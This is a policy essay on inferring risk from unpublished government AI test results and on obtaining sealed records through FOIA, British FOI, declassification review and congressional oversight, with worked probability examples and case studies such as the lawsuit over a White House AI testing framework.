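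If officials withhold every result by rule, 20 of the 100 unpublished models are dangerous, so the chance stays at 20%. Readers can no longer take silence as a warning about the 44 models, and they don't learn that the other 56 are safe. Someone who knows the publication rule therefore learns more from a government that publishes only good news than from one that publishes nothing.

A blanket rule has this effect only if officials adopted it for reasons unrelated to the results and make no exceptions. If they stopped publishing because an alarming result had just come in, the date of the rule is a clue to that result. If they tell reporters privately whenever a model passes, they are still releasing only good news. The halt to CAISI's publications reportedly covered all its assessments of AI models, so readers can infer little about any one model from the lack of a report on it since June.

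The 45% figure is sensitive to the numbers behind it. Each row below changes one thing in the original example.

| Change | Chance of a severe finding after silence |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Readers know that officials ran the test | 100% |
| The chance of a test is 95% | 83% |
| The chance of a test is 30% | 26% |
| The starting chance of a severe finding is 5% | 15% |
| The starting chance of a severe finding is 50% | 77% |
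| Officials publish only half of their reassuring results | 28% |
| Officials publish severe results and withhold reassuring ones | 7% |

The row with a known test repeats the unravelling argument. When it is uncertain whether a test took place, the probability that it did still matters a great deal. Raising that probability from 70% to 95% raises the answer from 45% to 83%. Looking for traces of a test is therefore often a better use of time than wondering about officials' motives.

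The row in which officials publish half of their good news is probably more realistic than the original example, because reports also go unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as a staff shortage or a company that won't give consent. The last row shows that silence can be reassuring, because officials who want to justify restrictions on AI will probably announce alarming results.

All these figures hold only if officials always follow their rule and the test is never wrong. If the test missed a quarter of dangerous models, the original 45% would fall to 41%, and a model with a published all-clear would still have a 6% chance of being dangerous. The 20% and 70% are invented, and for a real model a reader has to estimate them from whatever evidence there is.

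### When officials publish only some results

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to take in only a few facts. The salesman can then do best by reporting the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that each fact left out is no better than the worst one he heard.

A government fact sheet is often in the same position. Suppose officials ran ten comparable tests of a model's safeguards and published three, in which the model refused 99%, 97% and 94% of harmful requests. A reader should assume that the model refused at most 94% in each of the other seven tests, and perhaps far less.

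This only works if the reader knows whether officials want to play a danger up or down, and the Iraq white paper shows that they don't always play it down. Dudding (2021), in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that presidents have declassified information selectively many times to serve their political goals, misleading the public. If so, readers can reasonably suspect selection, but its direction depends on the goal. It helps to check whether the same officials have ever published something that hurt their own case, as the Bush administration did with the Iran estimate in 2007.

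### Are readers sceptical enough?

The models assume that readers draw the right conclusion from missing information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game. One player, the sender, had private information and chose whether to disclose it. Another, the receiver, had to act on the disclosure or on the sender's silence. The researchers also asked players what they expected of each other.

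Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. Because withholding bad news worked, unravelling stopped partway.

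Publishing only good news helps readers who take silence into account, but it misleads readers who believe the good news and draw no conclusion from silence. In the example, the second group would correctly treat 56 models as safe but still give each of the other 44 a 20% chance of being dangerous. They would expect about 9 dangerous models among the 100, when there are 20. Under a blanket rule, they would expect 20.

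The players needed repeated feedback to become sceptical enough, and the public seldom gets any because a classified test result may stay secret for ten years or more. In this respect the finding may carry over to AI policy particularly well. But the players knew the sender had something to disclose, so full scepticism was the right answer. In AI policy there may have been no test, so a reader who gives officials some benefit of the doubt may be correct. Journalists and advocacy groups are also probably more suspicious of governments than players in a game are of strangers.

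### Do people trust information more because it is secret?

Officials often refer to sealed evidence and ask people to trust them, and some research suggests this works. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, ran three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

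In another experiment, people read two real government papers from 1995 about a sale of fighter jets. The Lowy Institute reports that Belarus was selling the jets to Peru, and that the State Department wanted the United States to step in but the National Security Council did not. The researchers randomly chose one paper to describe as previously classified and described the other as always public. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the researchers as reporting that most people thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned.

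The remaining experiment used a 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. People who thought the memo had been secret rated it more useful, important and accurate. They also judged the council's decisions wiser.

The effect of secrecy on how people judge information looks small. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret*, reports average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11. The gap is 0.53, about a twentieth of the scale. Richey does not say how many people took part or how much their ratings varied, so we can't tell from the averages whether most participants rated secret information slightly higher or a few rated it much higher.

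The researchers said in The New York Times that people overvalue information simply because it is secret. Several readers of Schneier's blog suggested, more charitably, that officials may write more frankly for colleagues than for the public. That explanation seems fair, because the participants had no easy way to check facts about an old arms sale, and a "classified" label was a reasonable, if weak, clue.

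According to a commenter on Schneier's blog who had read the paper, the researchers chose obscure topics for the experiments because people already have opinions on familiar ones. Many people now have opinions about AI, so a secrecy label may change fewer minds about AI policy. But the participants could read the documents and judge the reasoning for themselves, whereas the public usually hears only that secret evidence exists, which could give the label more influence.

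*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues that comments from unnamed officials can raise public support for military action because people infer that the policy is succeeding, and it tests this in two survey experiments with nationally representative samples. The public also heard about the Mythos test of classified systems partly through an unnamed official, who made it sound less alarming. It is an open question whether people respond to reassurance about AI as they do to reassurance about a war.

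### Surveys of public trust

Americans don't seem to trust their government much on AI. In polling that CBS News reported in September 2026, nearly two-thirds thought US government policy would probably not ensure that AI is used appropriately.

CBS published this figure in an article about the White House's unpublished testing framework, but the figure is not evidence that the secrecy caused the distrust. People might doubt the policy because they think officials are too close to AI companies, don't understand the technology, or belong to the wrong party. The reported result does not separate these reasons from secrecy.

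*Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports an experiment that randomly varied the reason a government gave for negotiating in secret. People generally disliked the secrecy, but they accepted it more readily when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely. They were less tolerant when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

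Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI by telling one group that the government had published its testing framework, a second that it had withheld the framework for a stated security reason, and a third that it had withheld the framework without explanation. Differences in trust between the groups would show the effects of secrecy and of the explanation. If people react as they did to secret diplomacy, officials who withhold an AI result would lose less trust by giving a specific and believable reason.

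A believable reason for secrecy that later turns out to be false could do wider damage. Maxey and Butler (2025), in *Documents and democracy*, argue that the abuse of classified documents undermines both approval of the president and confidence in democratic institutions generally. If so, one agency's misuse of a secrecy label could make people trust another agency's honest AI tests less.

### Stating confidence when key evidence is sealed

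Someone who writes about AI risk often has to give a view before the evidence is public. These rules help to keep that view honest:

- Write "the government has published no result", which anyone can check, rather than "the government has found no problem".
- Say whether you mean that the model is dangerous or that officials know it is. In the worked example those chances were 45% and 32%.
- Give a range, and name the assumption that matters most. With the chance of a test anywhere from 30% to 95%, an honest answer in the example is "between about 25% and 85%, depending mainly on whether officials tested the model".
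- State your confidence as well as the probability, and keep it low if the estimate rests on guesses about officials' habits.
- When an official cites secret evidence, ask how close they were to it, what they want and how often they have been right before. Don't give the claim extra weight because the evidence is secret.
- Say what would change your mind. In the example, a statement that nobody had tested the model would bring the chance back down to 20%. If officials confirmed that they had tested it but still published nothing, the chance would rise to 100%, which gives officials who want to reassure people a reason not to confirm that a test took place.

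## Requesting release and suing for it

Someone who cannot tell whether officials tested a model can request records of the test. Under FOIA, a federal agency normally has to say whether it holds a record and give a legal reason for withholding any of it, so even a refusal can reveal whether the record exists. The main exception is a "Glomar" response, in which the agency refuses to confirm or deny that it has the record. An agency can do this only when saying whether the record exists would reveal exempt information.

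The best recent test of this route is a lawsuit over the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models. By the end of October the government had refused to release any pages of it, but in refusing it disclosed the document's title, length and date, and some of what officials had been doing before they finished it.

### The exemptions that matter for AI

FOIA has nine exemptions, and requesters who ask about AI risk mostly meet five of them.

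| Exemption | What it covers | Likely AI records | Where the claim may be weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | Cyber test results, the NSA's threshold | Officials may not have followed the classification order |
| 3 | Information that another statute requires agencies to withhold | Software flaws that companies report to the government | The statute may cover only part of the record |
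| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside government | Model details, customer lists | The agency may have produced the information itself |
| 5 | Internal records that a legal privilege would protect in court | Drafts, recommendations, legal advice | The privilege for deliberation does not cover a final policy |
| 7(E) | Law enforcement techniques, and guidelines that could help people evade the law | FBI rules on AI-generated media | The guideline may only restate public law |

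An agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016, it has been allowed to withhold the exempt parts only if it foresees some harm from disclosure or another law forbids release.

Exemption 1 is the hardest to overcome. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not review whether a document had been properly classified. Congress changed the law the next year, over President Ford's veto, and judges can now read the documents in private and decide whether officials classified them properly. But judges still give substantial weight to officials' sworn statements. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many of these cases, asks only whether the predicted harm is "logical" or "plausible".

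In 2013, that court deferred to the US trade representative and let the office withhold a document explaining how American negotiators interpreted the phrase "in like circumstances" in a set of trade talks. The Center for International Environmental Law had sued for the document, and a trial judge had ordered its release because he found the claimed harm implausible. Given that reversal, a requester is unlikely to persuade a judge that releasing an NSA cyber threshold would be harmless. Requesters usually have a better chance arguing that the wrong official classified the record or that the agency could release part of it.

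### Defining the record and choosing the agency

Requesters usually do best by asking for one or a few documents. In a 2026 lawsuit about the possible deployment of federal agents to polling places, Customs and Border Protection first found about 1.6 million potentially relevant records. A narrower search still found 116,779, according to a court order posted by Democracy Docket (2026). The judge set a pace of at least 1,000 pages a month (Law&Crime, 2026). At that minimum pace, the agency would need nearly ten years even if every record were a single page.

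Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, made a more precise request about the AI framework. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), dated 7 August, covers the framework's full text, the companies involved and the legal authority for it. The group also requested the same kinds of records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse announced in July through which the government and industry coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It also asked for the search terms officials used, which can later show whether they looked in the right places.

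The group told the court that it did not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds, which officials had the best reasons to withhold. A reporter who wanted the report on the imaginary water-utility test of March 2027 could likewise request only its summary and results, excluding the software flaw and the testers' prompts.

The choice of agency matters because FOIA does not cover the president's closest advisers. Courts have held, for example, that the National Security Council is not an agency under the Act. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) accepts that it is an agency, but it only proposed its first FOIA regulations in March, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026).

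Protect Democracy sent its request to ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It left out the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, which both helped write the framework and launch GOLD EAGLE. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a separate request. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) quotes him naming Homeland Security and NIST among the agencies carrying out the programme. Those agencies may hold copies that the four Protect Democracy asked do not.

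Small mistakes also delay requests. OSTP told Protect Democracy on 17 August that it had to send its request another way. The group did so on 25 August, 18 days after its original request, and the agency's response period restarted from that date.

### Filing, appealing and suing

An agency has 20 working days to answer a request, but many take far longer, partly because of the volume of requests. Bisht reports in *AI is changing both sides of FOIA. Here's how agencies should prepare* that federal agencies received about 1.7 million requests in fiscal 2025, the most on record. The Justice Department's backlog alone grew from 21,567 to 29,309 requests.

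A requester can ask to go to the front of the queue. One way to qualify is to be "primarily engaged in disseminating information" and to show an urgent need to inform the public about government activity. Journalists usually meet the first condition, and courts have twice ruled that Protect Democracy does. The agency must decide within ten calendar days whether to expedite the request.

ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal and appealed within two days. The Treasury and the export control bureau did not reply in time. ONCD had treated an earlier requester similarly. AFL (2026), a conservative legal group, asked ONCD in December 2025 for records on Biden-era disinformation policy. Within six days, ONCD refused to speed up the request, and AFL had heard nothing more when it sued in early 2026.

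If an agency refuses a request, the requester normally has to appeal within the agency before suing. The appeal is free and gives officials a chance to correct a poor search. The requester can skip it if the agency misses its deadline. A federal court in Washington ruled in 2004 that requesters can also challenge a refusal to expedite without appealing first.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, three days before the ordinary deadline for three of the agencies. It could do so because its main complaint was about speed. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) also demanded the records themselves, which was arguably premature. The group asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided. Judges weigh four things before granting one:

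- whether the requester is likely to win
- whether delay would cause harm that a later victory could not repair
- whether the order would harm anyone else
- whether it would serve the public interest.

Such orders are uncommon in FOIA cases, as Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) concedes. Judges have granted them when records would lose their value after an event such as an election or the end of the census. In February 2026 a judge ordered the Justice Department to expedite requests about its collection of state voter lists because the requests concerned approaching elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Ordered to Produce Records on Effort to Compile Voter Data* (2026).

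Protect Democracy gave three reasons for urgency. First, the liability protections that GOLD EAGLE relied on were due to expire on 30 September. Second, companies were releasing new models every few weeks under rules that outsiders could not see. Third, researchers were trying to learn from the July break-in at Hugging Face without knowing whether the government tested for that kind of failure. The first reason fits the earlier rulings best because it has a date. The second would make almost any request about AI urgent, so judges have reason to be wary of it.

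Protect Democracy's proposed order (2026) set deadlines of 15 September for completing the search and 30 September for producing the records and a Vaughn index. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month. The agreement probably concerned the timetable, since the group's lead counsel had just said she expected to settle a production schedule. An agency can still claim exemptions after agreeing to a schedule.

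#### The 132 pages

By mid-September, apparently in response to the lawsuit, OSTP had sent Protect Democracy 132 pages, which the group shared with the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reported that nearly everything of substance was redacted. He could learn little more than that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. The release did not disclose the framework's terms, but the names help researchers decide whose emails to request next.

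In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents naming the framework's trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. It dropped its demand for records of every company that officials had invited or considered.

### What the index revealed

On 30 October ONCD wrote on behalf of all four agencies that it was withholding all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total, and that no part could reasonably be separated and released. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) breaks down the records, based on the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted.

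| Records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The requester learned something from each row. The first confirms that the framework is a written document and that officials dated it one day before the deadline in Executive Order 14409. It also gives the length as seven pages, which is probably too short for detailed test methods, though the framework could refer to other documents that contain them.

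The first message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were already choosing who would get early access while they were still writing the rules. The practice continued after the lawsuit began, with the last message dated 17 September.

ONCD described the partners as cleared for early access, which supports the reports that the government approved OpenAI's partners for GPT-5.6. Some of the June messages may instead concern Anthropic's Mythos 5, which some organisations regained access to that week. One of the 28 records is a letter from the Commerce Department, which had restricted Mythos 5.

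ONCD said it withheld the names because the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. If so, an organisation that is not already a customer of a leading AI company may have little chance of becoming a trusted partner, however important its systems are.

Two gaps deserve a follow-up. The agencies cited the draft order as their record of the legal authority for both programmes and listed no separate legal memo about the framework. Perhaps nobody wrote one, or the Justice Department has it, or the search missed it. The agencies also listed no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, even though the request covered them. A new request to the Department of Homeland Security could help show whether such terms exist.

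### Challenging the refusal

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these exemptions by 6 November. Any later orders should appear under case number 1:26-cv-03064 in the federal court for the District of Columbia.

The framework is the requester's best target. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". Twelve weeks later ONCD claimed Exemption 1, which applies only to classified information. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, only part of the document may be classified, or officials may have classified it after the request arrived. The classification order allows officials to classify a document after a request, but only document by document and under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or another designated senior official.

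Protect Democracy can therefore ask who classified the framework, when and at what level. ONCD's letter used the phrase "grave damage to national security", which matches none of the order's three levels. The wording may just be careless, but a judge could reasonably want a sworn statement that uses the right test.

According to Fortune, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies reviewed a draft of the framework in Washington on 4 August. If that draft was classified, everyone who saw it needed a clearance. Showing a document privately to companies does not oblige the government to publish it, but it weakens the claim that publication would cause harm.

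It also weakens Exemption 5, which covers records that stay within or between agencies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the exemption did not protect communications with outsiders who were pursuing their own interests. The deliberative privilege should not protect a final policy either. ONCD could reply that the 31 July text was still a draft, since Fortune described a draft several days later, but the White House had by then announced that the framework was final.

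Agencies generally have to disclose final policies, and Hammond told The Daily Signal that final decisions like this are "textbook public records". He also said that these agencies "do not have executive privilege". But an agency can use Exemption 5 to protect communications with the president or his close advisers, and ONCD has claimed this privilege, which can cover a whole document, including facts and final decisions.

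For Exemption 3, ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical details about threats and defences that companies share with the government. The law might cover a sentence about a particular flaw, but it seems unlikely to cover rules that officials wrote for companies or a list of organisations with early access.

The names of trusted partners are harder to get released, because a company's customer list is a classic commercial secret. An attacker who wanted to steal a powerful model might also start with the organisations that have it. The requester's best reply is that a decision to clear a partner is the government's own information. A judge could also ask for the number of partners and their sectors, which would let the public see whether hospitals or water utilities were among them.

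The draft order is probably not worth a long fight, because Exemption 5 is meant for documents like this. Officials wrote the draft nine days before President Trump signed the final version, and it includes discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers.

The claim that nothing could be released looks weakest. Executive Order 14409 already states publicly that the framework is voluntary and allows up to 30 days' access. If the framework repeats those terms, releasing those sentences would harm nobody. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that some tests could involve classified information. That argument supports redacting some lines of the seven-page document rather than withholding all of it.

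### The FBI's rules on AI-generated election content

An agency can release most of its pages and still withhold important information. In February 2026 a researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked the FBI for six kinds of records about election work directed by the national intelligence office. The FBI answered seven and a half months later, on 13 October, and released 34 of the 41 pages it had reviewed.

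Cato (2026) reports that none of those pages answered the request. Most of the useful material was in an email chain the researcher had not asked for, about when agents may investigate AI-generated political content. The chain included a September 2025 background paper called "AI in the 2026 Election Space". The FBI left unredacted a statement that synthetic media is "generally considered protected free speech", but used Exemption 7(E) to black out the sentence listing the "general triggers" for a review.

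A foreign group that knew the FBI's triggers could design its fake videos to avoid them, which is also the argument for hiding an AI test's threshold. But if the triggers only describe conduct that is already illegal, anyone who avoids them is obeying the law, and the secrecy mainly keeps voters from learning when the FBI might investigate political speech. Outsiders cannot tell from the redacted page whether the triggers are limited in this way. Courts require relatively little justification under Exemption 7(E), so the FBI may win, though a judge could quickly read the one sentence in private.

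The researcher said he would appeal, because the FBI had apparently never searched for what he wanted, and file a new request for the triggers and the final guidance. Both steps make sense, and the first release gave him the title, date and office he needed to make the new request much narrower.

The FBI released 83% of the pages it reviewed and ONCD released nothing, but outsiders still cannot read the operative rule in either case. The share of pages released is therefore a poor measure of openness.

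### Mandatory declassification review

Someone who wants a particular classified document can instead ask for a mandatory declassification review, in which the agency must decide whether the information still meets the test for classification. The requester has to describe the document well enough for staff to find it. The agency can decline if it reviewed the same information within the past two years, or if the information is the subject of a pending lawsuit. Protect Democracy therefore cannot use this process for the records it is suing over.

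An agency normally has a year to decide on a request. The requester can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from agencies including the Pentagon, the State Department, the Justice Department and the National Archives. Requesters can check the filing deadlines against the revised procedures of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO).

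The panel has been much less deferential to agencies than the courts have. According to ISOO's figures, it released more text in about three-quarters of the documents it decided from 1996 to the mid-2010s, and it released roughly a quarter of all those documents in full. Its members know the classified material and often work for agencies that keep such secrets, so their decisions are good evidence that the original agencies had withheld too much.

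The same odds would probably not apply to records of a recent AI test. Many requesters have asked for documents that were decades old, whereas records of a 2026 test may still describe a current weakness. The panel is also slow. By the early 2020s more than a thousand appeals were pending, and many requesters had waited for years. An AI finding could lose most of its practical value in that time.

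A successful review removes only the classification, so other restrictions on the document still apply. The best candidates for review are single, identified documents that will matter to historians or later policy. The classified annex to President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI is a good candidate because its existence is public and the agencies that had to follow it probably kept copies.

### The British route

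In Britain anyone can request information from a public authority under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and the authority should normally reply within 20 working days. The request is free, but a central government department can refuse if finding the information would take more than about 24 hours of staff time. The Act covers UK AISI but not the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC.

Three exemptions matter most for AI risk:

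- Section 23 covers information that the security bodies supplied or that relates to them. It is absolute, so the department need not show any harm or consider the public interest.
- Section 24 covers other information that a department needs to withhold to safeguard national security.
- Section 35 covers the making of government policy, including communications between ministers.

Sections 24 and 35 are subject to a public-interest test. The department must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. The American FOIA has no general test of this kind, so a British requester has an argument that an American one lacks. She can argue, for example, that hospitals need to know whether a widely used AI model can attack their systems.

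Section 23 is stricter than anything in the American law. If the NCSC helped UK AISI with a cyber test, the department could try to withhold much of the report because it relates to a security body, even if every sentence is harmless. A requester might do better to ask about tests that UK AISI ran alone, or about subjects further from intelligence work, such as how well models persuade people.

Once ministers have announced a decision, the statistics that informed it lose their protection under Section 35 as policy-making material. A result such as "9 of 20 runs" might count as a statistic, so a requester should ask for the figures separately from the advice.

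After a refusal, the requester can ask the department to review its decision, then complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal. These steps are free but together can take more than a year. A minister can also sign a certificate stating that section 23 or 24 applies, which the requester has to challenge at the tribunal.

British requesters have obtained some records about AI. In 2025 the technology department released the questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT in his official work to *New Scientist*. The same year a tribunal ordered the tax authority to say whether it held information about using AI to check claims for research tax credits. The authority had refused to confirm or deny this, and the Information Commissioner had agreed with the refusal. Neither case tested whether the national security exemptions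 apply to a UK AISI evaluation. The ecosystem assessment that Green Alliance obtained is a closer parallel, and the government published only a shortened version of it.

### When each route is worth its cost

People can also ask officials to publish. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump to ask for the AI framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left. ARI (2026), one of the two lead signatories, published the letter, in which the organisations accept that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

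The request was sensible because it allowed officials to withhold the real secrets. But they had no duty to agree, and seven weeks later ONCD withheld the whole text. The letter may still have been useful in Congress, whose leaders received copies.

| Route | Cost and likely wait | When it is worth using |
|---|---|---|
| Public letter | Little money; officials need never reply | When officials are free to publish and many groups agree |
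| FOIA request | Usually little money; a month by law, often much longer | When the record is narrow, or when a refusal would itself be useful |
| FOIA lawsuit | A court fee of several hundred dollars and a lot of lawyers' time; months or years | When the agency is ignoring a deadline or has a weak legal claim |
| Declassification review | Usually little money; a year or more, then perhaps years at the panel | When the requester can identify one classified document and can wait |
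| British request | Free; about a month, then perhaps more than a year of appeals | When a department holds the information and the security bodies had little to do with it |

Filing a request costs little, so it is worth doing whenever someone can describe the record, but a lawsuit needs a stronger justification. Protect Democracy had good reason to sue because it wanted a final policy that officials had described as unclassified. It got an index 12 weeks after its request. If a lawsuit substantially succeeds, the court can order the government to pay the requester's legal costs.

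Someone who wants the NSA's threshold has much less reason to sue. Judges would probably accept the agency's explanation, and a year of litigation might yield only a sworn statement that the number is secret. That person could better spend the time requesting unclassified records related to the threshold, such as the number of models reviewed, the dates of the reviews and the rules for telling a company its result.

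## Checking secret AI work through legislatures, auditors and inspectors

A FOIA requester will probably never see the NSA's threshold, but can still ask whether anyone outside the agency has checked it. Members of Congress, auditors and inspectors general can read analysis that requesters cannot, and some can force officials to hand it over. They can rarely disclose what they read, however, so the public mostly has to judge whether they looked and whether anything changed afterwards.

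### What members of Congress can see and repeat

Members of Congress can see classified information by virtue of their elected position, without a security clearance, but their staff need one. In practice, what members see depends on which committees they sit on. The law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities, which include most of the NSA's work. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it answers mainly to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, and no comparable law requires officials to keep those committees informed about AI tests.

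If security agencies take over more of the testing, oversight will tend to move from committees that usually meet in public to ones that usually meet in private. Analysts quoted in the Hindustan Times reprint doubted that findings would still reach the public and other researchers.

Officials often prefer to give members of Congress a closed briefing in a secure room, where they present their conclusions, take questions and leave with their papers. A briefing is quick, but members hear what officials chose to present, and they cannot compare it with the internal analysis unless they also get the documents. FOIA's exemptions are not a valid reason to refuse a committee those documents. For example, an agency may withhold a test report from a reporter because it contains a company's trade secrets, but it cannot refuse the House Science Committee on that ground.

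A committee can also issue a subpoena, an order to produce records or testify. The majority party normally controls this power, and enforcement against officials is slow. If an official refuses, the House or Senate can vote to hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department, which is part of the same administration, decides whether to prosecute. The House can sue instead. It subpoenaed Don McGahn, President Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

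AI companies cannot claim executive privilege, so a committee might get a test result faster by demanding the company's copy. Trump's November order to federal contractors makes this harder, because a company could lose its contracts for handing over anything the administration considers confidential.

Congress can attach conditions to funding. In December 2025 it held back a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon gave committees unedited videos of strikes on suspected drug boats. It could likewise hold back some of the NSA's funds until the agency explains how it sets the threshold for covered frontier models. Such a condition becomes law only if the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto, so members usually put it in a bill that he needs.

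#### Releasing classified material

The Senate adopted a procedure in 1976 for releasing classified information that the executive branch wants to keep secret. The Intelligence Committee votes to disclose the information and notifies the president, who has five days to object. To object, he must certify in writing that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The committee can then refer the matter to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and then votes.

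The Senate has apparently never used the procedure to overrule a president. The House has a similar rule, which its Intelligence Committee used in January 2018 to release a Republican memo about the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. Trump did not object, so this did not show what happens when Congress and the president disagree.

A member of Congress can also disclose secrets on their own. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and the Supreme Court held in 1972 that this covered Senator Mike Gravel, who had read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting. But a member's colleagues can still punish the disclosure by taking away a committee seat or even expelling the member.

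Most members therefore only hint. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn how the government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a counterterrorism law. He could not say that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, which the public learned two years later when Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents. Wyden's hint was accurate, but outsiders could not check it or do much with it. By contrast, Senator Warner's claim about Mythos was specific enough to alarm people, but no document supported it.

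### Auditors, inspectors general and the privacy board

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and has about 3,500 staff. It accepts requests from a committee's top minority member as well as its chair, so members who cannot issue subpoenas can still use it. GAO has a legal right to agency records, including classified ones, and can sue for most of them, but not for records of foreign intelligence activities. Intelligence agencies have long argued that only the intelligence committees may examine those activities. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed GAO's suit for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, and GAO did not appeal. It now gets sensitive records mostly by negotiation.

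GAO could therefore examine CAISI's spending, staffing and publication decisions fairly easily, but would find it harder to examine the NSA's benchmark. GAO's own position has been uncertain. A House committee proposed in 2025 to cut its budget by about half, though Congress kept it level at roughly $812 million. Orice Williams Brown became acting head in December 2025, when Gene Dodaro's 15-year term ended.

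Inspectors general work inside the agencies they check. They can read nearly all of an agency's records, subpoena documents from companies and take complaints from staff. The defence secretary, unlike the commerce secretary, can stop an inspector general's inquiry to protect intelligence matters, but must tell Congress why.

The president can remove inspectors general, which weakens their oversight. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them. The White House offices that run the AI framework have no inspector general. If CAISSI's senior officials move there, the Commerce Department's inspector general may no longer be able to review some of their decisions.

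The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes. In 2014 it reported publicly that it had found no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the next year. The board could do similar work on AI surveillance, but its remit does not cover whether a model can attack a power grid. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it with one member, two short of a quorum. Its ability to issue new reports may depend on whether it has since regained a quorum.

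Suppose officials seal CAISSI's report on the imaginary water-utility test of March 2027. An NSA official has classified the flaw in the pump controller, and a confidentiality agreement with the AI company covers the rest of the report.

| Who | What they could probably read | What they could tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| A member of an intelligence committee | The classified flaw, if the NSA shares it as an intelligence matter | Nothing classified, unless officials declassify it or the release procedure succeeds |
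| A member of the House Science Committee | The unclassified report, if the committee demands it | The "9 of 20" result, if the committee agrees to publish it |
| A GAO auditor | CAISSI's records, and the NSA's after negotiation | A public report, with sensitive details in a restricted version |
| The Commerce inspector general | Nearly all of CAISSI's file | Whether the unit handled the result properly |
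| A member of the privacy board | Probably nothing, because the test did not concern counterterrorism | Nothing |

### Why secrecy silences complaints

Political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, members of Congress routinely inspect an agency's work for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens, companies and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain when something is wrong. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols use up time on work that turns out to be fine, while a complaint points to a problem some voter already cares about.

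Secrecy still allows patrols, because cleared members and their staff can read the files, but it stops most people from raising an alarm. A hospital manager can't complain that testers missed a danger to her systems if she doesn't know that they tested for it. Members prefer to rely on alarms, and patrols of secret work bring them few political rewards because they can't tell voters what they found. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart made the related argument that intelligence has few organised interest groups to push Congress into action.

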